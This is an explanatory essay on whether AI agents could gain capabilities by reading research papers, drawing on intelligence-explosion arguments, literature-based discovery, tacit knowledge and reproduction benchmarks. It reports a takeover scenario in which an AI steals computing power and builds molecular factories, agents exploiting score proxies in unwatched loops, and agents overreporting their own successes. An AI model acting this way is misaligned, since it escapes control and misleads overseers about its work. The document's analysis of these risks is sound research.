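# Whether AI systems can improve their own capabilities by reading published research

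## What it would take for an AI system to improve itself by reading research

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better AI system, which then helps to produce a better one still. One concern is that an AI system could improve itself using published research. This is narrower than the scenario writers on the subject have mostly imagined, in which a machine redesigns itself by reasoning. Scientists publish papers on how to train AI models, speed up software, lay out computer chips, control robot arms and alter microbes. A capable AI system with internet access could find such a method, get it to work somewhere its inventors never tried, and end up with better software, hardware or physical skills than its developers gave it. It could also learn dangerous techniques this way, or pass them to people who could not have used the papers on their own.

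AI systems already search for papers and summarise them on request. The dispute is about whether they can carry out the steps needed to turn a good summary into a working improvement.

### Where the concern comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. His argument does not depend on reading, and it makes no use of the paper's chapter on recall and information retrieval.

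I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treated it as a question about rates of return. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron releases. A chain reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. For AI, the question is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. In the scenario with a very high *k*, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, until it can predict the shapes of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the products to build molecular factories, and builds faster processors with those. The machine again develops the technology through its own thinking, though it is hard to picture it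 managing any of this without a good deal of the biochemistry literature.

In another scenario from the same work, most of the pressure to improve any one AI comes from outside it, from other AIs and from academics who publish their results. Yudkowsky compared this with national economies. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China was catching up on knowledge that others had already produced. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that one project would pull ahead with improvements it had not shared. Catching up by reading research is fast and easy, but it takes a system only as far as the published work, and every rival can read the same papers. To go further, a system has to apply a method somewhere new or connect findings that nobody had put together, the second of which researchers call literature-based discovery.

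The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the plainest version of the idea. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be very low for "content", because a smart AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much better. *Superintelligence 8*, the same group's summary of a later chapter, lists technology research among the "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, along with hacking and social manipulation. A skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially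 better at it than the rest of civilization combined.

### Six steps from a paper to a capability

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a bare model, which someone calls once, from an agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools and memory. The software that turns a model into an agent is called the harness. It includes the standing instructions, the browser or code editor, the memory files, and the rules for when to stop. Both people and the agent itself can edit the harness without retraining the model.

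To gain a lasting improvement from a paper, an agent has to find the paper, interpret it, rebuild the method, adapt it, check that it works, and keep the result. Each step can be demanding. Suppose a climate archive uses an agent to transcribe handwritten ships' logbooks, and the agent misreads 6% of the temperature entries. Suppose also that a hospital group has published a method for reading handwritten ward charts. Its software reads each table twice, once along the rows and once down the columns, and rechecks any cell where the two readings differ.

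To *find* the paper, the agent has to recognise that its problem is with handwritten tables, because a search for "logbook" will miss a paper that never mentions ships. To *interpret* it, the agent has to work out which part of the method matters. The hospital also used sharper scans and a medical dictionary, so the double reading may or may not account for most of the gain.

To *rebuild* the method, the agent writes the code and discovers that the paper doesn't specify how far two readings must differ before the software looks again. The hospital's programmers know this, but it is the sort of tacit knowledge that papers leave out. If the agent's version reaches the published error rate on the hospital's own charts, that is a reproduction. The agent then has to *adapt* the method to logbooks, which, unlike ward charts, have ditto marks and columns that run across two pages. Making a method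 work on a new problem is called transfer.

To *check* the result, the agent needs something to check it against. The archive has 200 pages that volunteers transcribed by hand, and on these the errors fall from six in a hundred to four. A verifier is a procedure that tells whether an attempt worked, such as a test suite, a benchmark score, a proof checker or a sensor reading. (Chen and colleagues reserve the word for checks that are guaranteed to be sound, and call the looser ones judges.) Without the 200 pages, the agent would have only its own assessment, which is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse.

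Finally, the agent has to keep what it gained by saving the code and a note on how to use it where the next session will load them. In Chen and colleagues' ordering, a revised answer is lost when the task ends, a weight update made during the task lasts for the session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

An agent can fail at any one of these and do well at the others. It might reproduce the hospital's result perfectly but make no progress on the logbooks, or solve the logbooks and have to start from nothing the next day.

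### Learned in training, or looked up at work

In the example, the agent searched for the paper, but it might not have needed to. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text that include research papers, and a model trained on the ward-chart paper may produce the double-reading trick without looking it up. Models are good at retaining ideas that appear in many documents, but much worse at retaining the exact settings in a paper that few people cite. An agent that looks up the paper can consult its exact wording, but only while it is working on the task.

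Bostrom's remark about reading the whole internet assumed that an AI would reach human level before doing that reading. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* doubted this, suggesting that such a system would already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Developers later built language models in much this way, which suggests that a large part of the gain from reading is a one-off that current models have already had. Another commenter replied that the ability to use text might appear suddenly, so weaker systems could read the same pages and gain little from them. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because a model may have absorbed a paper and still be unable to reproduce its method, while a stronger successor trained on the same text may be able to.

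A model's training data ends at some date, so the model can access later papers only if it looks them up or someone supplies them. These papers therefore provide the clearest test of what reading contributes. When an agent applies a method from a famous older paper, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether it read the paper or remembered it from training.

Whether a model learns a paper's contents in training or reads the paper later also matters for secrecy. Taking a paper off the internet doesn't remove it from models that have already learned its contents. Data filtering, which removes documents on a chosen subject from a model's training data, won't stop an agent from opening those documents in a browser.

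### What "its own capabilities" can mean

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what precisely the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question has no single answer, because a method from a paper could change the model's weights, the harness around the model, the software and chips it runs on, or the robots and instruments it controls.

An AI system can be improved by training its weights, which takes data, computing power and access to the weights, or by changing its harness, which takes only a text editor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same division, separating updates to the model from updates to prompts, memory and tools. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system meant to do both, finds that there has been little connection between the two lines of research. It also finds that harness edits mostly improve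 the engineering, such as how the program parses answers or retries after an error, and rarely yield specialist reasoning that the model could not have produced with some other prompt.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) expresses the same limit formally. It describes a system as a pair (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the frozen weights and *C* is the harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools around them. It assumes there is a maximum quality, *V\**(*W*), that the system can reach with any harness the model can construct. Edits to *C* then approach *V\**(*W*) without exceeding it, and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture raises this ceiling. Nobody knows how high the assumed ceiling is. The paper also warns that frozen weights don't prove a system will level off soon, because the set of harnesses the agent can build may be growing. Reading could expand that set,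 since a paper may describe a tool that the agent could build but would never have thought of unaided.

Improvements to software and chips let a model give the same answers sooner or at lower cost. In robotics, an agent might train a better controller for a gripper while the language model directing the robot stays the same. Each of these changes leaves the rest of the system as it was. The archive's agent, for example, reads logbooks better, but its weights are unchanged and it is no better at chemistry.

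In the logbook case, the system also gets no better at improving itself, so the case is not recursive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The loop does not have to be a single program that rewrites itself, and may run through many agents, people, automated tests and computers. Yudkowsky gives the example of a tool that fails this condition, an optimizing compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler that makes the same optimizations as before, so repeating the process brings no further speedup.

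Even when a tool helps its makers improve it, the help may be tiny. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A runaway process would require the improved tool to do a large share of the work on the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with the same main title as the one by Chen and colleagues, reports that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it finds no reliable acceleration yet.

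### Improvement without reading

An agent can also make improvements without reading papers. The best-known pattern is the autoresearch loop, popularized by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy through a small public program. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) lists its steps: the agent changes the code that trains a language model, runs a fixed-length experiment, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, records the result, and repeats, overnight if needed. The training script is only about 630 lines long. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Karpathy reported that agents found improvements to the model's design and settings over hundreds of these experiments.

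No step in that loop requires reading a paper. With a quick verifier and enough attempts, trial and error can produce large improvements, so it is the main alternative explanation when an agent with access to the literature gets a good result. The harness is another possible explanation, because some research harnesses come with fixed experiment cycles or specialised roles for several agents. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* concedes that this makes it hard to separate the harness's contribution from the agent's. The score is also only a proxy for what people want. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* points out that the loop gives an agent hundreds of consecutive chances to exploit the gap with no human watching, so a rising score may not mean that the agent has found a better method, whether from the literature or elsewhere.

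Salvaggio doubts that closed loops can keep going on their own output, and compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If that is right, published research is an obvious source of fresh material, and reading should help most where trial and error has stalled. This is a guess that experiments can test.

### What did the reading add?

When an agent does better after reading a paper, the improvement may come from the paper, what the model learned in training, trial and error, or help from people. Kinds of evidence differ in how well they separate these causes. Theoretical arguments concern whether papers contain enough to learn from. Reproduction tests usually give the agent its paper, so they provide little evidence about whether it could find one. Ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the loss, come closest to isolating the effect of papers when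 the component removed is access to them. Studies in which AI systems improve AI methods can show that a loop works without showing where its ideas came from. In case reports from the sciences and robotics, specialists may have chosen the problem, the paper or both. Trials with people measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with their other resources, usually the internet, where they may be able to find the same papers. Attempts to withhold knowledge take the documents away and measure what ability is left.

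For each of them, we should ask what the reading added. The archive could answer this for the logbooks in a day or two by running the same agent for the same number of hours, with the same 200 pages to check against but with the hospital's paper blocked. If the errors still fell to four in a hundred, the paper had added nothing that the agent could not get elsewhere.

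## Theoretical arguments for and against learning from papers alone

Scholars studied how much a reader can learn from published research long before anyone could test this by hiding a paper from an AI agent. Information scientists found that papers can together imply things no scientist has noticed. Sociologists who visited laboratories found that papers often omit what a reader needs to repeat the work.

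### Conclusions nobody had drawn

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, reviewed ten years of searching for it. For example, one set of medical papers might show that a substance, A, changes some condition of the body, B, and another set might show that B affects the course of a disease, C. Anyone who read both sets could infer that A might affect C. But if neither set cites the other, and no third paper cites them together, possibly nobody has read both, and the evidence may have been in print for years without anyone making the connection.

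Swanson's first case linked dietary fish oil (A) to Raynaud's syndrome (C), a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for finding such links, describes how Swanson found this one. A search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then looked through the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson drew on 25 articles about fish oil and blood, and 34 about how similar changes in the blood might help Raynaud's patients.

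Two years later, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a test of the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long exposure to cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes over six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's on its own, the doctors could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine given olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit.

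Swanson cited the trial in a letter to an information-science journal as support for the method. It offers some support, but the groups were tiny. The doctors may also have reached the idea independently, because they had their own reason to try fish oil. Its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. There was more evidence for Swanson's second case, from 1988, which connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate links. By 1996, more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements.

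In this case, reading produced hypotheses good enough to test, and some did well when tested. But a person did most of the reading. Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, listed for its user the words shared by two sets of article titles, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. They thought that recognising a meaningful link required a high level of subject expertise, and that the ambiguity of ordinary language was an obstacle to automating it. Language models have removed much of that second obstacle. They can read the articles as well as the titles and explain why a link might matter.

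### More pairs than anyone can examine

*Recombinant Growth*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1998), gives a reason to expect a great many such links. It treats new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the better plant varieties that an agricultural research station breeds by crossing existing plants. Each of *n* methods can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten methods give 45 pairs. A thousand give 499,500, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about forty years of full-time work. Scientists mostly read within their specialties and never consider the great majority of these pairs, but an agent that reads quickly and runs in many copies could consider all of them.

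The main theme of Weitzman's paper is that growth is ultimately limited far more by people's ability to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form than by their ability to generate ideas. Weitzman did not conclude that growth would be explosive.

Literature-based discovery soon ran into the same limit. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, scanned 12.9 million medical records for 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other items, and counted two items as associated if one record mentioned both. Of about 6.4 billion possible pairs, 10.9 million were associated. But almost any two items were connected through a third, because a few items, such as "blood", had links to nearly everything. It is therefore easy to find indirect links but hard to tell which are worth a scientist's time.

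Wren then ranked the candidates for Raynaud's by how many intermediate links each shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th on a second ranking designed to favour specific links over vague ones. Magnesium ranked higher for migraine, at 166th and 458th. Wren also pointed out that Swanson had not been choosing from an open list like this one.

The rankings somewhat understate how well reading can work. Wren's program counted words without understanding them, and an expert or a language model would immediately discard entries such as "females". Fish oil also scored low partly because hardly anyone had followed up the idea. Wren found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's, and three of those were about text mining. The other two were the Albany trial and a study that found no significant effect in patients with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a syndrome in which Raynaud's is one of many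 symptoms. Still, a better reader would only shorten the list, and somebody would have to test the remaining entries.

### What papers leave out

Swanson's method assumes that the useful facts have been written down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists also rely on tacit knowledge. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definition appears in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, describe it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Longer papers would give an AI system the knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, but reading could not give it knowledge that is impossible to write down.

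The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later visited five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

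Researchers had left some details out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because the builders did not know that they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. People working from a circuit diagram, which shows which parts connect but not how long the wires should be, naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

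Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation here could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

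MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took the argument further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections, they argued that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them. Producing a credible design on paper is a lesser task, which an American laboratory once gave to three physicists with no weapons experience and only unclassified sources.

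This may apply less to AI systems. Collins thought the laser was probably an unusually good illustration, because the field was new and the work was done by hand. Software is at the other extreme, since when researchers release their code, the reader gets most of the apparatus along with its description.

Collins also claimed that tacit rules run through all knowledge, including algebra. He argued that no list of the ways people have used the symbol *x* could guide anyone in using it next time. Language models are strong evidence against this, because they learned to use *x* from a vast collection of examples and now do research mathematics. Enough text can evidently convey some know-how that nobody ever stated as a rule. That doesn't help with the capacitor, because before Collins's interviews there may have been no text in which the length of the wire made a difference.

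### Finding the missing details by experiment

The obvious reply is that an agent able to run experiments doesn't need complete instructions, because it can start from an incomplete paper and work out the rest. Collins conceded that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything, and his own evidence suggests this was realistic. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. The banister rail was a similar discovery.

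An agent can feasibly work out what a paper leaves unstated by trial and error if experiments are quick. Suppose a paper omits ten yes-or-no choices, and the method works only when all ten are right. Trying all 1,024 combinations would take about 17 hours at a minute per trial, but almost 20 years at a week per trial. The search is far shorter if each correct choice improves the result a little, because the agent can then settle the choices one at a time in about a dozen trials. The laser's builders had no such partial improvements to guide them, since their device looked right but did nothing.

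The example also favors the agent by assuming that it knows which ten choices to vary. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a case in which nobody knew. Russian scientists had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories needed about twenty years to repeat the result. According to an editorial in Nature, one obstacle was a greased thread used in the experiment. The Western researchers struggled for years with different lubricants before they noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. An agent could have tested every commercial grease without trying skin oil.

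Simulation is cheaper, but a simulated laser includes the high inductance of long wires only if someone thought to model it. Some experiments are also too dangerous for trial and error. A wrong guess about a drug dose or a pressurised vessel can hurt someone, so people will want to approve each attempt, and the agent loses the speed that made the reply convincing.

### Two calculations

An agent has to complete six steps, from finding a paper to keeping the result. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 95% per step, it completes them about 74% of the time. A moderate improvement in reliability at each step therefore nearly triples how often the agent completes the whole process, which could look to an outsider like a sudden new ability.

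The six steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A paper that is easy to interpret is probably also easy to rebuild, so successes will tend to occur together. If a single underlying difficulty decided all six steps, the overall success rate would be 80%. Second attempts also help. If an agent notices each failure and gets one fresh try with the same odds, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step, and to 78% for the whole sequence. This gain depends on noticing failures promptly. If the agent misreads the paper in the second step and finds out only in the fifth, the work in between is wasted.

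The other calculation estimates what share of the transfers that pass an agent's verifier are sound. Suppose that 1% of the transfers the agent thinks of are sound, and that the verifier passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are sound, and 90 of those pass. The other 9,900 are unsound, and 990 of those pass. Only 90 of the 1,080 that pass, or about 8%, are therefore sound.

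| Assumption changed | Sound ones that pass | Unsound ones that pass | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Verifier passes every sound candidate | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Verifier passes 0.1% of unsound candidates | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 10% of candidates are sound | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Rejecting more of the bad candidates helps far more than recognising more of the good ones, which makes little difference. An agent can sometimes reject more bad candidates by repeating the check. A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, would leave 81 sound candidates and 99 unsound ones. Asking the same model twice is not an independent check, because it will probably make the same mistake again.

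The last row may be the best theoretical reason to expect reading to help at all. A published method has usually worked for somebody, so methods taken from papers should be sound more often than methods the agent makes up. How much more often is an empirical question, and the advantage presumably shrinks as the new problem gets further from the one the method was used on.

Together, the two calculations imply that agents should succeed with published methods where checking is quick and exact, and mostly fail where it is not. An agent trying to make a program faster can time it and rerun the tests in seconds. A proof checker accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones. Training a small model and scoring it on unseen data is a slightly less reliable check, because the score depends partly on luck, and an agent that tries thousands of changes will find some that scored well only by chance.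 Checking is much harder in medicine. The Albany trial ran for 17 weeks, so a thousand such trials, run one after another, would take more than three centuries. On this view, the main advantage of the archive with the logbooks is its 200 hand-transcribed pages, because an agent can check its results against them.

Checks that are easy to run but inexact may even do harm. With the 10% error rate above, an agent that checks ten times as many candidates ends up with ten times as many false ones, and these will be hard to find if the agent builds later work on them.

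### When the published result is wrong

Papers are often wrong, contrary to the assumption so far, and relying on a chain of them increases the risk of error. If the two links in an A-B-C argument are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 49%. A search for surprising connections may also favour errors, because a false finding can connect two unrelated fields as easily as a true one, and nobody in either field will have expected the connection.

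A hypothesis may already be refuted or qualified elsewhere in the literature without anyone noticing. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists this as one of several kinds of undiscovered public knowledge, and Swanson and Smalheiser found a possible example. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect link suggested that it could also worsen patients' cognitive problems. An agent that reads widely could catch such conflicts more often than a specialist does, if it looks for reasons to doubt a paper as well as for methods to borrow.

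When the correction isn't in print, the agent has to try to rebuild the method itself, and if the attempt fails, it can't easily tell whether the paper is false or just missing a detail. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up. An agent may likewise discard a good method, or it may spend weeks on a bad one. This is less of a problem when the agent only needs something that works. If a published trick for speeding up software doesn't speed up the agent's own program, the agent can drop it after a few minutes' testing without finding out whether the paper was right.

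## Tests of whether AI agents can reproduce published research

Before an agent can adapt a published method to a new problem, it usually has to get the method working on the original problem. Researchers test this first step with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every agent attempts under the same rules. For a reproduction benchmark, they choose papers, decide how much of the authors' material to give the agent, limit its time and computing power, and set the criteria for success. The agent then works alone, often for hours, and a grader compares its results with the paper's.

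The meaning of a score depends on what the agent is given and how its work is graded. An agent with the original code may only have to install and run it, which takes little understanding of the paper. An agent with only the paper has to interpret the method and rebuild it. Some graders give credit for each part of a reproduction and others only for a complete one, and agents score far higher with partial credit.

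### PaperBench and the scores since

The best-known of these tests is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025. It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, singled out for presentation in 2024. Each agent received a paper, clarifications from its authors, one graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models) and 12 hours to write a program that reproduced the paper's results. It could browse the web but could not open the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction. The researchers then ran the program on a clean machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

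With help from an author of each paper, the team broke the 20 reproductions down into 8,316 small requirements. Some cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its output matches the paper. Each requirement is graded pass or fail, and a paper's score is a weighted average of these grades. An agent can therefore earn a moderate score for sensible code that never produced a matching result. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model did the grading. When its grades were compared with those of human graders, it scored 0.83 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect.

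The best agent in the main experiment, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. The researchers had also wanted to test the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's usage limits prevented it. Most of the models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work piece by piece, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

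Eight people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning tried to reproduce four of the papers, making three attempts at each, and could use AI assistants. On the three papers they worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. This comparison somewhat favors the people, because it uses their best attempt out of three but o1's average. o1 took an early lead but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people, who had started slowly, were ahead after a day.

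Scores have risen only slightly since then. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on all 20 papers with GPT-5.5, a leading model that spring, in OpenAI's coding harness Codex. It averaged 29.45%, with individual papers ranging from 1.5% to 57%. Their own system, AiScientist, reached 33.73% using the Chinese model GLM-5. The same model scored only about 22.5% in the simpler harnesses from the original test, so about a third of AiScientist's score came from better organisation. Its agents record their plans, failed experiments and diagnoses in shared files for later agents to read. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because a different model graded the work.

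OpenAI uses ten of the papers as one of its tests for AI self-improvement. Agents in this version cannot browse the web, so they have only the paper and what they learned in training. In its safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI said the model scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best-performing model. Based on this and three other tests, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 fell short of a good mid-career research engineer, the level required for a "High" rating in self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level either.

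### With and without the authors' code

PaperBench agents never see the authors' code, but an agent looking for a useful method would use the code if it were available. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference access to the code makes. They first had a language model check what authors had released with a sample of papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Of the 687 papers the model could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and trained weights, and another 44% came with code but no weights. Another 13% were testable but had no code. It is therefore unusual, at least in this field, for an agent to have to work from the text alone.

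The benchmark has 100 of these papers, split almost equally among the three situations. For each paper, the researchers chose one target result from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For one method of adapting image-recognition models, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite photographs. The agent had to run the experiment itself and get within a stated tolerance of the target. The results below are for the strongest agent overall, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

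| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the authors' model | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, though the data were public | Write the method from the paper | 4 of 33 (12%) |

Each agent made one attempt at each paper, so the samples are small. The drop from 41% to 27% could be chance, but the drop from 41% to 12% is probably too large to be. The other agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. All four did worst on the papers without code, where Muse Spark scored highest, at 15%.

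None of these was among the strongest models available in September 2026. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so RECLAIM probably understates what agents could do by then. The decline when the code is missing may apply to stronger models better than the rates do.

Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model sort the 400 attempts by what went wrong. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong file from those the authors had released. Another 76 attempts were faithful but missed the target.

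The unchecked attempts are the hardest to excuse, because the paper being reproduced states what the answer should be. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper before using computing time on it. They seldom had to rebuild anything, because in 58 of the 73 successful attempts the agent ran the authors' own program. Most of RECLAIM's successes therefore show skill at getting other people's software to run. That skill is useful to an agent looking for improvements, but it draws on the text of the paper much less than rebuilding does.

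More computing power would not have helped these agents. Each paper came with a computing budget matched to its experiment, and failed attempts used 29% of it on average. The twelve most demanding papers had budgets of 96 hours each on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Across 48 attempts at those papers, the agents used 6.2% of the time and reproduced one result. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers needing more computing are also more complicated, because they more often call for a full training run. The unused time doesn't show that reproduction takes little computing, since an agent that persisted might still have needed every hour.

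The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, judged only 10 of its attempts successful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader found 27. Three people who graded the attempts without seeing Claude's verdicts mostly agreed with it (F1 of 0.82). An attempt cost about $12 on average, cheap enough to try a paper many times. But if an agent as inaccurate as MiniMax-M2.7 saved every attempt it reported as a success, it would store at least three failures for every real success.

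### Nearly right, and still wrong

Many of the failures in RECLAIM were partial reproductions. When it had to train the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers but fully reproduced only nine. Muse Spark got at least a partial result on 23. A larger test from October 2026 shows the same gap between partial and full reproduction with better models and outside machine learning.

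*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antennas, optical chips, computational chemistry, biology and robotics. Agents work entirely on a computer, using the specialist simulators that scientists in each area use. This makes mistakes easy to miss, because a program can run perfectly and produce believable numbers for an antenna that isn't the one in the paper. After each attempt, the researchers erased the results, reran the agent's program with no network connection, and gave credit only for what the rerun produced.

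The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, with an average partial score of 59.08%. It scored above 90%, which the researchers counted as a full reproduction, on 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was just behind, with help from an older model, Claude Opus 5, on the 12% of tasks that Fable refused. Both were among the strongest public models of that autumn, so weak models don't explain the low rate of full reproductions.

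| Model | Partial score | Full rate | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| Average of all ten | 49.3% | 8.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

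The last three columns break the score down by stage. Modelling covers setting up the right experiment, execution covers running it properly in the simulator, and validation covers analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Every model scored lowest on validation. On one task, about a component that passes light into an optical chip, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Across all the models, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those, about one in six, were full reproductions.

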